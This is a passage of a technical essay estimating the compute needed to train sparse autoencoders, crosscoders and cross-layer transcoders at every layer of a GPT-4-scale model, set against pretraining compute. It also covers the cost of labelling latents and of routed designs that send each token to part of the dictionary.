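Because the residual stream is a running total, a feature can stay in the stream long after the model computes it. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a preliminary research note from Anthropic, gives an example in which a model combines two features into a third over two layers and then keeps all three. Separate dictionaries for the few layers involved would have 13 latents in total for only three features.

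A feature can also be spread across layers from the start, which Anthropic calls cross-layer superposition. Adjacent layers read from and write to the same residual stream, so they can work almost in parallel, each computing part of a feature. A dictionary trained on one layer's output would find only that layer's part. Researchers therefore have a reason to study layers together even if they have enough compute to train a separate dictionary for each.

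The most direct way to share is to train one ordinary dictionary on activations from every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, tried this on small open models, mostly from the Pythia family, and got reconstruction errors comparable to those of single-layer dictionaries. In the reference case, sharing would reduce the number of weights by a factor of 100 but wouldn't reduce the arithmetic, because every token would still supply 100 activations to train on. Lawson and colleagues note that the compute is about the same as for training a separate dictionary of that size at each layer.

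They found that a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, but at different layers for different tokens. They had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on through later ones. The variance in the layer where a latent was active was about a hundred times larger across many tokens than for a single token. In larger models, latents were active at more layers, and neighbouring layers had more similar activations. That trend favours sharing one dictionary across layers at frontier scale, but the largest models tested had only about 3 billion parameters.

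Latents may not have stayed active across layers because features change direction from one layer to the next. Lindsey and colleagues found that features' directions were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. A dictionary with one fixed direction per latent may therefore need several latents to follow a single feature through the model. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this drift by first applying a separately learned linear transformation at each layer, but this didn't clearly make latents active at more layers.

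### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder deals with drift by giving each latent a different direction at every layer. For activations $a^l$ at layer l, it computes one shared set of latent activations, f, and uses them to rebuild every layer:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W^{l}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^{l} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^{l} = W^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b^{l}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

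A crosscoder needs only one latent for a feature that persists across layers, but that latent has an encoder row and a decoder column for each layer. A crosscoder with a billion latents across 100 layers therefore has as many weights as 100 separate billion-latent dictionaries and uses as much compute per token. It saves compute only if it can match those dictionaries with far fewer than a billion latents.

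A cross-layer transcoder is a cheaper design for studying how a model computes its features. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. With n latents at each of L layers, the number of decoder weights is

$$n\,d\,\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the number of layers. At 100 layers, this means 5,050 decoder matrices instead of 100. With dense code, compute grows in the same way.

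Sparse kernels remove nearly all of the extra arithmetic, because that arithmetic is all in the decoders. For Gemma Scope 2's multi-layer models, Google DeepMind used a variant of OpenAI's kernels and reported that compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. But the kernels don't reduce the number of weights.

The table gives the average cost of one latent in a 100-layer model, in multiples of the width d (calculated).

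| Design | Weights per latent | FLOP per token, dense | FLOP per token, sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer autoencoder | 2d | 12d | 2d |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 51.5d | 309d | 2d |
| Crosscoder on all layers | 200d | 1,200d | 200d |

The crosscoder gains least from sparse kernels because its encoder has to read every layer to score each latent, while a cross-layer transcoder reads only one. If a cross-layer transcoder with a billion latents in total needed 600 billion tokens, training it would take $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with ideal kernels, the same as a single-layer dictionary of that size. But its weights and optimiser state would occupy about 11 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of 57,000 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, compared with 2,200 for the single-layer dictionary.

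Anthropic has trained the largest cross-layer transcoders with published sizes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) used up to 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting all layers together. The largest runs used about 3 billion and 16 billion tokens, respectively. When Anthropic moved from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet to every layer of Haiku, it therefore kept the total number of latents about the same, with far fewer per layer.

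Ameisen and colleagues didn't publish the compute for these runs, but they estimated what similar ones would take on Gemma 2.

| Subject model | Latents in all layers | Tokens | FLOP | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

These estimates are for code without sparse kernels, which Anthropic hadn't used. The team thought the kernels could reduce compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers, or about 21 for Gemma 2 9B. But Anthropic's activation function also sends training signals to inactive latents, and the kernels would drop those signals. Ameisen and colleagues thought this might not matter but hadn't tested it.

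Smaller groups can also train cross-layer transcoders if the subject model is small. In *CLT-Forge*, a training run on 300 million tokens, with 65,536 latents at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

Sharing across layers doesn't seem to make error fall faster as dictionaries grow. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, which lets a transcoder divide its active latents among layers, error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.16. That exponent is close to the one in OpenAI's formula for GPT-4. At that rate, halving the error would take about 76 times as many latents. The test covered only 8,192 to 32,768 latents.

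These models may also be less faithful to the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports tests on a toy model whose true workings were known. The transcoders replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step calculations that gave the same output. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this, since skipping the intermediate steps takes fewer active latents. Preliminary evidence from real language models suggests that some of the apparent redundancy between layers could be intermediate computation.

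### How much the layers overlap

To save training time, Google DeepMind started each multi-layer model in Gemma Scope 2 from dictionaries it had already trained on single layers. It had trained these with the Matryoshka method, which orders latents so that the first ones in a dictionary form a usable smaller dictionary. The team at first combined these smaller dictionaries from each layer, but many of the combined latents represented nearly the same concept at different layers.

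To solve this, the code went through the dictionaries in order, starting with the earliest layer. After choosing a latent, it found the most similar latent in each later dictionary and excluded it from selection. It measured similarity by the dot product between the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. The space saved went to latents for other concepts, which gave much better coverage of the whole model.

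As described, this procedure excludes the closest match however weak it is, so it doesn't measure redundancy. The technical paper gives no figure for how many latents were true duplicates, and lists matching persistent features between adjacent layers as an open problem. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) describes a way to match latents in existing dictionaries using only their weights, but accurate matching became harder when more than 100 latents were active. Matching latents after training also doesn't reduce the compute used to train them.

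*ReSAE* (2026) provides more evidence of overlap. It trains dictionaries only on the part of an activation that a linear map can't predict from an earlier layer. On Pythia-1.4B, this produced fewer near-duplicate directions. The reconstructions captured less of the activations' variance but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced the activations at several layers at once.

Lindsey and colleagues' comparison on an 18-layer model is the best basis for estimating the compute needed to cover every layer. They trained one crosscoder on all the layers and a separate autoencoder on each layer, choosing the best dictionary size for each compute budget. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty on latent activity. But at large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the separate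 autoencoders to reach the same loss.

That result implies a great deal of overlap. Per token, a crosscoder takes the same compute as 18 separate dictionaries that each have as many latents as it does. If both methods used the same number of tokens, twice the compute means the crosscoder had twice as many latents as each separate dictionary, or a ninth as many as all 18 combined. If the number of tokens grew in proportion to dictionary size, the crosscoder had only 1.4 times as many latents as each separate dictionary. By these estimates, the average feature lasts for 9 to 13 of the 18 layers.

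The estimate is rough, since equal loss doesn't guarantee that the two methods found the same features, but Lindsey and colleagues' sample of 50 crosscoder latents is broadly consistent with it. Most were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and many remained substantial across most or all of the model. The team also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, hoping to keep most of the benefit for less compute. Performance improved steadily as the window widened, so no width stood out as the best compromise.

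Nobody has published a similar comparison for a frontier model, so applying the estimate to 100 layers requires a guess about how many layers a feature lasts in a deeper model. If features last for the same number of layers as in the small model, a reference model with a billion distinct features would have about 100 to 140 million at each layer. If they last for the same share of the layers, each layer would have about 540 to 760 million. Training a separate dictionary of this size for every layer would take between $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in total, assuming ideal kernels and the n^0.65 law.

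## Dictionary cost compared with pretraining cost

With ideal kernels, training a billion-latent dictionary at each of the reference model's 100 layers takes about $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, about 75 times the $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP assumed for pretraining the model. With about 80 million latents per layer, training the dictionaries would take as much compute as pretraining. With 16 million, the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, it would take 8% as much.

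### What counts as pretraining compute

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. The usual 6ND rule gives the compute, where N counts only the active parameters (those each token uses) and D is the number of pretraining tokens. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a post from the AI start-up Magic, uses the same measure to compare Magic's models with open-weight ones.

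*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage of training, post-training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach models to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training. Including post-training in the denominator therefore hardly changes the comparison for GPT-4. It matters more for models since late 2024, when developers found ways to improve reasoning with far more post-training. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

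Neither the dictionary nor the pretraining compute figure includes failed runs or the experiments that lead up to a model, which take much more compute than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about \$5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and roughly estimated that training GPT-4.5 cost between \$200 million and a little under \$500 million. A year's research compute therefore cost 10 to 25 times as much as one large training run, although OpenAI also trained other models that year. If the same ratio applied to the reference model, its dictionaries, which take 75 times as much compute as pretraining, would take 3 to 8 times a year's research compute.

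Templeton and colleagues compared the compute needed to train dictionaries with the compute "needed to train the underlying models", which most naturally means the final training run. The ratios below therefore exclude experiments for both the dictionaries and the models.

### How reliable the estimates are

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most figures for commercial models are outside estimates. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence.

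| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Confidence | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | Low precision | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | Low precision | Hardware and training time |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | High precision | Parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | Low precision | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ | Speculative | Likely scale relative to other models |
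| Grok-3 | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | High precision | Hardware, training time and xAI's statements |

Estimates from benchmark scores are the weakest. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and DeepSeek-V2's compute was overestimated by a factor of 4.6. The entry for GPT-4.5 may be too low for this reason. Epoch AI's later article suggests that GPT-4.5 cost nearly as much to train as xAI's Grok 4, which would normally mean several times more compute than the table lists.

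As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Grok 4 had been out for more than a year by then, although Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Either growth has slowed or developers have not disclosed larger runs.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on December 4 that outsiders had overestimated the company's training compute, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that the figure includes post-training, so pretraining alone took less still. A reply to that post pointed out that Anthropic's biggest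 models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

The 2026 frontier therefore covers a wide range, from below $10^{26}$ to at least $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

### The ratio as a formula

For a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter, the cost ratio takes a simple form. A standard transformer layer has about $12d^2$ weights, with $4d^2$ in the attention block and $8d^2$ in the MLP. A model with L layers then has about $12Ld^2$ parameters, and pretraining takes

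$$6 \times 12Ld^2 \times D = 72\,L\,d^2 D$$

Training a dictionary of n latents at every layer takes $2LndT$ with ideal kernels. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{1}{36} \times \frac{n}{d} \times \frac{T}{D}$$

The fraction 1/36 is the product of 2/6 and 1/12. With sparse kernels, training a dictionary takes two operations per encoder weight, compared with six per weight for the model, and a model layer has twelve $d \times d$ blocks of weights. With dense code, the fraction becomes 1/6.

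The second factor, n/d, is the expansion factor, the number of latents per component of the activation. It is about 87,000 for $2^{30}$ latents and a width of 12,288, compared with tens or hundreds for most published dictionaries. The third factor, T/D, is the dictionary's token budget as a share of the pretraining text, and is about 4.6% in the reference case.

If every layer has a dictionary, the number of layers, L, cancels out of the ratio of dictionary cost to pretraining cost, because both costs are proportional to L. For a single dictionary at one layer, the ratio is smaller by a factor of L.

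The formula works well for dense models whose dimensions are public. For GPT-3, $12Ld^2$ gives 174 billion parameters, close to the actual 175 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 15.6 trillion pretraining tokens. If OpenAI's growth law for the token budget held for this model, training dictionaries with a billion latents at every layer would take about 70 times its pretraining compute. This estimate doesn't depend on guesses about GPT-4's design, so it is a useful check on the reference case.

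The designers of a mixture-of-experts model can choose how many subnetworks each token uses, independently of the width. The number of active parameters then needn't be near $12Ld^2$, and the calculation has to use the actual number, N:

$$\text{cost ratio} = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{L\,n\,d}{N} \times \frac{T}{D}$$

The reference model's width and depth would give a dense model 181 billion parameters, but its assumed pretraining compute implies 270 billion active parameters. The dense formula puts the ratio of dictionary cost to pretraining cost at 112, and correcting for the extra parameters lowers it to 75. A model with fewer active parameters than its width suggests would have a higher ratio than the formula gives.

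Mixture-of-experts models may also need more latents per FLOP of pretraining than dense models. Only the parameters active on each token add to pretraining compute, but the inactive ones can store knowledge too. If the number of features depends on everything a model has stored, a mixture-of-experts model would have more features than a dense model pretrained with the same compute. Nobody has published a measurement of this.

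### The GPT-4-like model

The table applies the formula to the reference model, assuming ideal kernels and a token budget that grows as $n^{0.65}$. All figures are calculated, and each dictionary's compute is given as a multiple of the model's pretraining compute.

| Latents per layer | Tokens | One layer | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 million (a billion in total) | 30 billion | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
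| $2^{24}$, OpenAI's largest | 40 billion | 0.0008 | 0.08 |
| $2^{25}$, Anthropic's largest | 63 billion | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| 78 million | 110 billion | 0.01 | 1 |
| $2^{27}$, about 134 million | 155 billion | 0.024 | 2.4 |
| $2^{30}$, about 1.07 billion | 600 billion | 0.75 | 75 |
| $2^{40}$, about 1.1 trillion | 54 trillion | 70,000 | 7 million |

The last column follows a single rule:

$$\text{cost ratio} \approx \left(\frac{n}{78 \text{ million}}\right)^{1.65}$$

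The break-even size is a little over twice the size of the dictionary Anthropic trained in 2024. As dictionaries shrink below the break-even size, the compute needed to train one for every layer quickly becomes small compared with pretraining. Compute grows faster than dictionary size, so a dictionary 14 times the break-even size takes 75 times the compute.

For a single layer, the ratio reaches one at about 1.3 billion latents, which is also Olah's estimate of how many features a dictionary would need to include San Francisco's coffee shops and similarly rare concepts. If Olah was right, decomposing one layer of a GPT-4-like model would take about as much compute as pretraining the whole model.

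At a trillion latents per layer, the upper end of OpenAI's range, training the dictionary for a single layer would take about 70,000 times as much compute as pretraining GPT-4. Estimates at this scale are therefore of little use for planning.

### What moves the result

The next table changes one assumption of the reference case at a time.

| Change to the reference case | Cost ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 75 |
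| Token budget stays at 40 billion | 5 |
| Token budget grows in proportion to n | 320 |
| Token budget corrected for OpenAI's unconverged run | 140 to 540 |
| Dense code instead of ideal kernels | 450 |
| One layer instead of 100 | 0.75 |
| A billion live latents per layer, at Anthropic's death rates | 9,000 |
| A billion distinct features, each lasting for many layers | 1.5 to 42 |
| A billion latents in total | 0.04 |

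Dictionaries with a billion latents per layer would cost more than pretraining at any plausible token budget. For the costs to be equal, the budget would have to fall to 8 billion tokens, or about seven per latent. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would then appear only eight times, which is probably far too few for a latent to learn it. Better kernels wouldn't lower the projected cost, because the reference case already assumes ideal ones. With a plausible token budget, the dictionaries would cost less than pretraining only if they had fewer latents or covered fewer layers.

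The effects of these assumptions also multiply. For the same dictionaries on the same model, the ratio is about 1,900 with a proportional token budget and dense code, but 5 with a fixed budget and ideal kernels. The estimate of 75 could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

Errors in the pretraining estimate matter less. If GPT-4 took half the assumed compute, the ratio would be 150 and the break-even size about 50 million latents. If it took twice the assumed compute, the ratio would be 38 and the break-even size about 120 million. The ratio is proportional to the assumed width for a fixed pretraining compute.

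The second-to-last row of the table comes closest to what people usually mean by a model with a billion concepts. It uses the estimate, based on Anthropic's 18-layer model, that features persist across many layers. At the low end of that estimate, a feature lasts for about 10 of the reference model's 100 layers, and the total cost is close to that of pretraining. At the high end, features last for most of the layers, and separate dictionaries relearn the same concepts.

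### Frontier models of 2025 and 2026

More pretraining compute lowers the ratio if the dictionaries stay the same. At $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the scale of Grok 4, the ratio for a billion latents per layer falls from 75 to about 3. This assumes that the model has the same width and depth as the reference model, which is possible if the developer used the extra compute for more text or more active experts. However, models trained with more compute are usually wider and deeper.

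The last column below is a rough correction that assumes parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, and that width and depth grow in proportion to each other. Under these assumptions, the product of width and depth grows as the cube root of compute. All figures are calculated.

| Training compute | Comparable models | Break-even latents per layer, same width and depth | Ratio at $2^{30}$, same width and depth | Ratio at $2^{30}$, wider and deeper |
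|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | GPT-4 | 78 million | 75 | 75 |
| $10^{26}$ | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 200 million | 16 | 27 |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Grok 4 | 540 million | 3 | 9 |

Grok 4's figure covers the whole training run. If a substantial part of that was post-training, the ratio of dictionary cost to pretraining cost alone would be higher than the ratio in the table.

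The middle row may be a better guide to current models. McCandlish put most of this year's Claude models below $10^{26}$ FLOP. If those models had the reference model's dimensions, a billion latents per layer would take more than 16 times their training compute. The ratio would be lower for any that are narrower or have fewer layers.

More efficient pretraining raises the ratio, because it reduces the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to train its dictionaries. McCandlish attributed many recent gains in capability to better algorithms rather than more compute. Magic reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. That is about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or roughly half of what GPT-3 took. Even if Magic's model were only a third as wide as the reference model, a billion-latent dictionary for one of its layers would take more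 than 30 times the model's pretraining compute.

The number of very large training runs is rising, but the best models may not be among them. According to Epoch AI, Grok-3 was the first model to exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP, in February 2025, and the trend implied around 30 such models by the start of 2027. But Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its compute. For a model trained with three times GPT-4's compute, the reference dictionaries would still take 25 times as much compute as pretraining.

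### Larger models need larger dictionaries

The fall from 75 to 3 also assumes that a more powerful model needs no more latents than GPT-4. Gao and colleagues found evidence against this when they trained dictionaries on models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 latents active per token, the dictionaries for larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Adding latents also reduced the error more slowly for larger models, so the difference in the number of latents needed for small and large models grew as the target error was lowered.

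The trend was shown as curves, with no fitted formula for how dictionary size should grow with the model. Greater pretraining compute lowers the ratio of dictionary cost to pretraining cost, but enough growth in the dictionaries would cancel that reduction. If the dictionaries for a model with Grok 4's compute needed 6.8 times as many latents as GPT-4's, with width and depth unchanged, the ratio would return to 75. If the model were also wider and deeper, 3.6 times as many would be enough. Neither figure seems extreme, since pretraining compute rises 24-fold between the two models.

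Under Anthropic's frequency rule, however, the dictionary size needed depends on how rare a concept is, not on the size of the model. If researchers look for the same concepts in a larger model, they don't need a larger dictionary, and the ratio of dictionary cost to pretraining cost falls.

But a larger model has usually been trained on more text and has learned rarer concepts. In the reference case, a billion latents cover every concept that appears at least 13,000 times in the model's pretraining data. A model with 24 times the compute would have about 4.9 times as much text under the square-root assumption, so applying the same threshold to its own data would require 5.2 billion latents per layer. The ratio would rise to about 125. Whether dictionary cost falls relative to pretraining cost as models grow therefore depends on whether researchers want to find a fixed set of concepts or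 also the rarer ones that larger models learn.

Neither calculation is conclusive. Reconstruction error is a poor measure of how many features a dictionary contains, and OpenAI's result covers one family of models at one level of sparsity. Wider activations may also be harder to rebuild from 32 latents for reasons unrelated to rare concepts. Still, the ratio of 3 is not a reliable forecast for 2026, because the only published experiment on the question found that larger models need larger dictionaries.

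### Anthropic's claim

The paper's version of the claim holds for a dictionary of several hundred million latents or more at every layer. It follows almost directly from Templeton and colleagues' judgement, in the same paper, that they were probably orders of magnitude short of all the features in the layer they studied. Their largest dictionary for that layer had about 12 million live latents. In the reference model, ten times as many latents at every layer would take about twice the pretraining compute, and a hundred times as many would take about 90 times the pretraining compute.

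The claim was about Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that probably took less compute to train than Claude 3 Opus. Epoch AI estimates that Opus took slightly less than GPT-4. The claim is more likely to hold for a smaller model. For a dense model, halving the width doubles the ratio of dictionary-training compute to pretraining compute if the number of latents and both token counts stay the same.

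The methods of the time also made the claim more plausible. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, and its training method made sparse kernels harder to use. With dense code and OpenAI's token budgets, training even a 34-million-latent dictionary at each layer of the reference model would take about 1.5 times the pretraining compute. The token budget is the least certain part of this estimate, because Anthropic didn't publish its own and may have used far fewer tokens.

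Anthropic's public announcement is harder to defend because it omits the words "in all layers". For a single layer of the reference model, a dictionary of a billion latents takes three-quarters of the pretraining compute with ideal kernels and 4.5 times the pretraining compute with dense code. One layer would need about 5 billion latents to reach ten times the pretraining compute with ideal kernels. If the whole model has only a billion features and each appears at just one layer, the announcement is wrong by a wide margin, since the ratio of dictionary compute to pretraining compute is 0.04.

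Templeton and colleagues also called the cost untenable. Seventy-five times GPT-4's pretraining was out of reach in early 2024, but data centres have grown quickly since. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that one site could complete that many runs in a month. At that rate, the arithmetic for all 100 dictionaries would take less than four months. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, which would reduce the time to about ten days.

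These times depend on dictionaries using processors as efficiently as language models do, and on the code being able to divide the work among so many chips. They also don't account for what else a company could do with the world's largest data centre for a few months. For a GPT-4-like model, the cost is no longer impossibly high, but it is still very hard to justify, and by the time such a data centre exists, newer models will be the ones that most need explaining.

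### Costs outside the ratio

The ratio includes only one successful training run per layer, but a team first has to find settings that work. Templeton and colleagues varied the number of latents and training steps across many smaller runs, then tried different learning rates at the best combinations. They found that the best learning rate fell as a power law with compute, and they extrapolated this trend to choose rates for their larger runs. Gao and colleagues also tuned small dictionaries and extrapolated to larger ones.

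Tuning this way can take little compute, because compute falls steeply with size. A run at an eighth of full size takes about 3% as much compute as the full run. A series that starts there and keeps halving, with four learning rates at each size, would add about 19% to the compute for one layer (calculated). Starting the same series at half size would nearly triple the compute for that layer. If the settings worked for the other 99 layers, the added compute would be small relative to the total in either case.

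Extrapolation can fail, though, and a failed full-size run would waste up to 75% of the reference model's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had to limit the size of gradients in their GPT-4 dictionaries to keep training stable at higher learning rates. At large scale, the extra objective for reviving dead latents occasionally produced invalid numbers, so their code set it to zero when this happened to keep the run from collapsing.

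A dictionary also has a short useful life, because a newly pretrained model has its own directions for the same concepts and researchers have to train new dictionaries for it. Templeton and colleagues described dictionary learning as a one-time cost, compared with probes that need a new dataset for each concept, but this is true only within a given model. Epoch AI lists GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 separately, and OpenAI released all of them within about two years. Further training of an existing model is a milder problem, since Wang and colleagues used one dictionary to compare GPT-4o before and after they trained it to misbehave. But a dictionary trained before the change may lack latents for what the model learned afterwards.

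Using the finished dictionaries also takes a lot of compute, because finding the active latents for a token requires the same full pass through the encoder as training does. For all 100 layers of the reference model, this takes about 4,900 times as much compute as the model needs to process the token. Researchers could do this for selected transcripts but not for everything a widely used model reads and writes. If they already know which latent they want, they can calculate only that latent's score before the selection step, which takes almost no compute.

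Finally, a latent is of little use until someone knows what it responds to. Templeton and colleagues already had too many latents to inspect one by one, so they relied on labels written by a language model. They warned that the number of features would remain a problem even if all other problems were solved. At one minute per latent, a person would need about 9,000 working years to inspect a single reference dictionary.

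Automatic labelling is much faster but still takes a lot of compute. Suppose a model as large as the subject model reads and writes 2,000 tokens to label each latent. Labelling one layer would then take about 5.5% of the pretraining compute, and labelling all 107 billion latents would take 5.5 times the pretraining compute (calculated). This total is only about 7% of the compute for training the dictionaries. If its labels were good enough, a model with a tenth as many active parameters could do the labelling with a tenth of the compute.

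Checking the labels could take more compute than writing them. A label such as "the word *stop*" may fit every example that activates a latent, even if the latent responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop". To catch this, an evaluator has to test the label on text where the latent is inactive. Gao and colleagues found such tests extremely compute-intensive when GPT-4 predicted each latent's activity, and noted that the problem gets worse as latents become more specific. If each label in the reference case were tested on another 100 passages of 64 tokens, labelling and checking together would take about 23 times the pretraining compute.

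Gao and colleagues used a cheaper method that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns, though it can capture only very simple ones. It builds each description from up to 16 examples and tests it on another 16. Collecting those 32 examples for a latent that fires once in a billion tokens takes about 32 billion tokens of text, or 5% of the reference training budget, so a team would do best to record them during the last part of training. It could also put off labelling most latents until they become active in a text that someone is investigating.

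## Ways to lower the cost and how far they go

Training the reference dictionaries takes about 75 times as much compute as pretraining. That compute would have to fall 75-fold to match pretraining and 750-fold to reach a tenth of it. Sparse kernels can't contribute to either reduction, because the estimate already assumes ideal ones.

For the lower target, a tenth of pretraining compute, the compute for running the subject model also matters. If all 100 layers share the forward passes, these take 1.5% of pretraining compute, which leaves 8.5% for the dictionaries and raises the required reduction in their compute to almost 900-fold. If each layer needs its own passes, the passes take 78% of pretraining compute, so better dictionaries alone could not bring the total down to a tenth.

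Apart from sharing latents across layers, researchers can lower the cost by doing fewer operations per token or training on fewer tokens. Saving memory doesn't change the cost ratio, but a run then needs fewer machines. All the figures below for the reference case are calculated.

### Routing each token to part of the dictionary

An ordinary ("flat") dictionary scores every latent for every token. A routed dictionary skips most of this work by dividing the latents into groups called experts, like the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the simplest version in 2024. It handles each activation in four steps:

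1. A small router, with one row of weights per expert, scores the experts and converts the scores to probabilities.
2. The code sends the activation to the most probable expert and ignores the others.
3. That expert scores its own latents, keeps the k highest and decodes them like an ordinary autoencoder.
4. The code multiplies the result by the expert's probability, so that the reconstruction error can also train the router.

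A second training objective encourages the router to send equal numbers of activations to all the experts. With N experts and ideal kernels, the compute per token is about

$$2d\left(\frac{n}{N} + N\right)$$

The first term is for the chosen expert's latents and the second is for the router. When the router is small, the saving is close to N.

The main tests used the residual stream of GPT-2 small. With 24,576 latents split among 128 experts, each token took up to 128 times less compute than in a flat dictionary of the same size. The reconstructions were worse than those of a flat dictionary that also kept the k highest scores, but mostly better than those of older designs. In a fairer comparison, at equal error, Switch dictionaries with 8 or 64 experts often needed about a tenth as much compute as flat ones, but they also needed more latents.

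The loss of quality was small on the residual stream, where the reference case also places its dictionaries. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and eight experts, explained variance fell from 96.1% to 95.5%. The loss was much larger in some other parts of the network. At one MLP output in GPT-2, the reconstructions preserved 70% of the model's performance, down from 89%.

Duplicate latents probably explain much of the loss. Features don't divide into separate groups that never appear together, so several experts have to learn the same common features. In the routed dictionaries, 5 to 10% of latents had a near-copy elsewhere, compared with none in the flat dictionary.

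In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) got a worse result from single-expert routing. In their tests on GPT-2, a Switch dictionary with 24,576 latents and 32 experts didn't beat a flat dictionary of 768 latents that used the same compute. Their own design sends each activation to between two and eight experts and keeps the k highest-scoring latents across them. It also amplifies the differences between latents within an expert by a learned factor. With 32 to 128 active latents, its error was 37 to 43% lower than the next-best method's. Most of the gain came from using a second expert.

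The two papers' results for Switch dictionaries may differ because their experts differ in size. Each of Xu and colleagues' 32 Switch experts had 768 latents, no more than the width of the activation. In the earlier paper's comparisons at equal compute, each expert had 24,576 latents, and the routed dictionaries did clearly better. A billion-latent dictionary would have large experts, so the earlier result is probably the better guide. Xu and colleagues' main comparison leaves out a flat dictionary with the same total of 24,576 latents, so it doesn't measure how much routing lowers quality at a fixed size.

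### A billion latents with routing

Suppose the reference dictionary has 1,024 experts with about a million latents each, and each token goes to one expert.

| One layer of the reference model | Flat | Routed |
|---|---|---|
| Latents scored per token | 1.07 billion | 1.05 million |
| FLOP per token | $2.6 \times 10^{13}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{10}$ |
| FLOP for 600 billion tokens | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ |
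| Cost ratio for 100 layers | 75 | 0.07 |
| Weights | 26 trillion | 26 trillion |
| Memory for weights and optimiser state | 422 TB | 422 TB |
| Memory for one batch of scores | 280 TB | 0.3 TB |

Routing each activation to one expert cuts encoder compute about a thousandfold, to slightly less than OpenAI's 16-million-latent run used. The number of stored weights hardly changes, because every expert has to remain available, so a run would still need about 2,200 accelerators to hold the dictionary. Communication between them would be easier, since each activation has to reach only the machines that hold its expert.

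Routing reduces the running time by less than it reduces the arithmetic. On 2,200 accelerators, scoring a batch of 131,072 tokens takes 1.6 seconds with the flat dictionary and under 2 milliseconds with the routed one, but updating all the weights still takes about 40 milliseconds. The run would take about two days instead of nearly three months, a 40-fold saving. Better code could eliminate much of the update time by updating only the latents that were active in the batch. This would work if Adam uses only the current gradient, as Google DeepMind configured it for both Gemma Scope suites, because a latent with no gradient then doesn't change.

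A routed dictionary might not learn the rarest features. A feature that appears once in a billion tokens has about 600 examples in the reference budget. If the router sends those examples to four experts, depending on what else is in the text, each expert gets about 150 examples and has to learn its own copy of the feature. Sending each token to several experts would help, and activating eight out of 8,192 smaller experts would keep the compute per token about the same as in the table.

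### Factorised and hierarchical encoders

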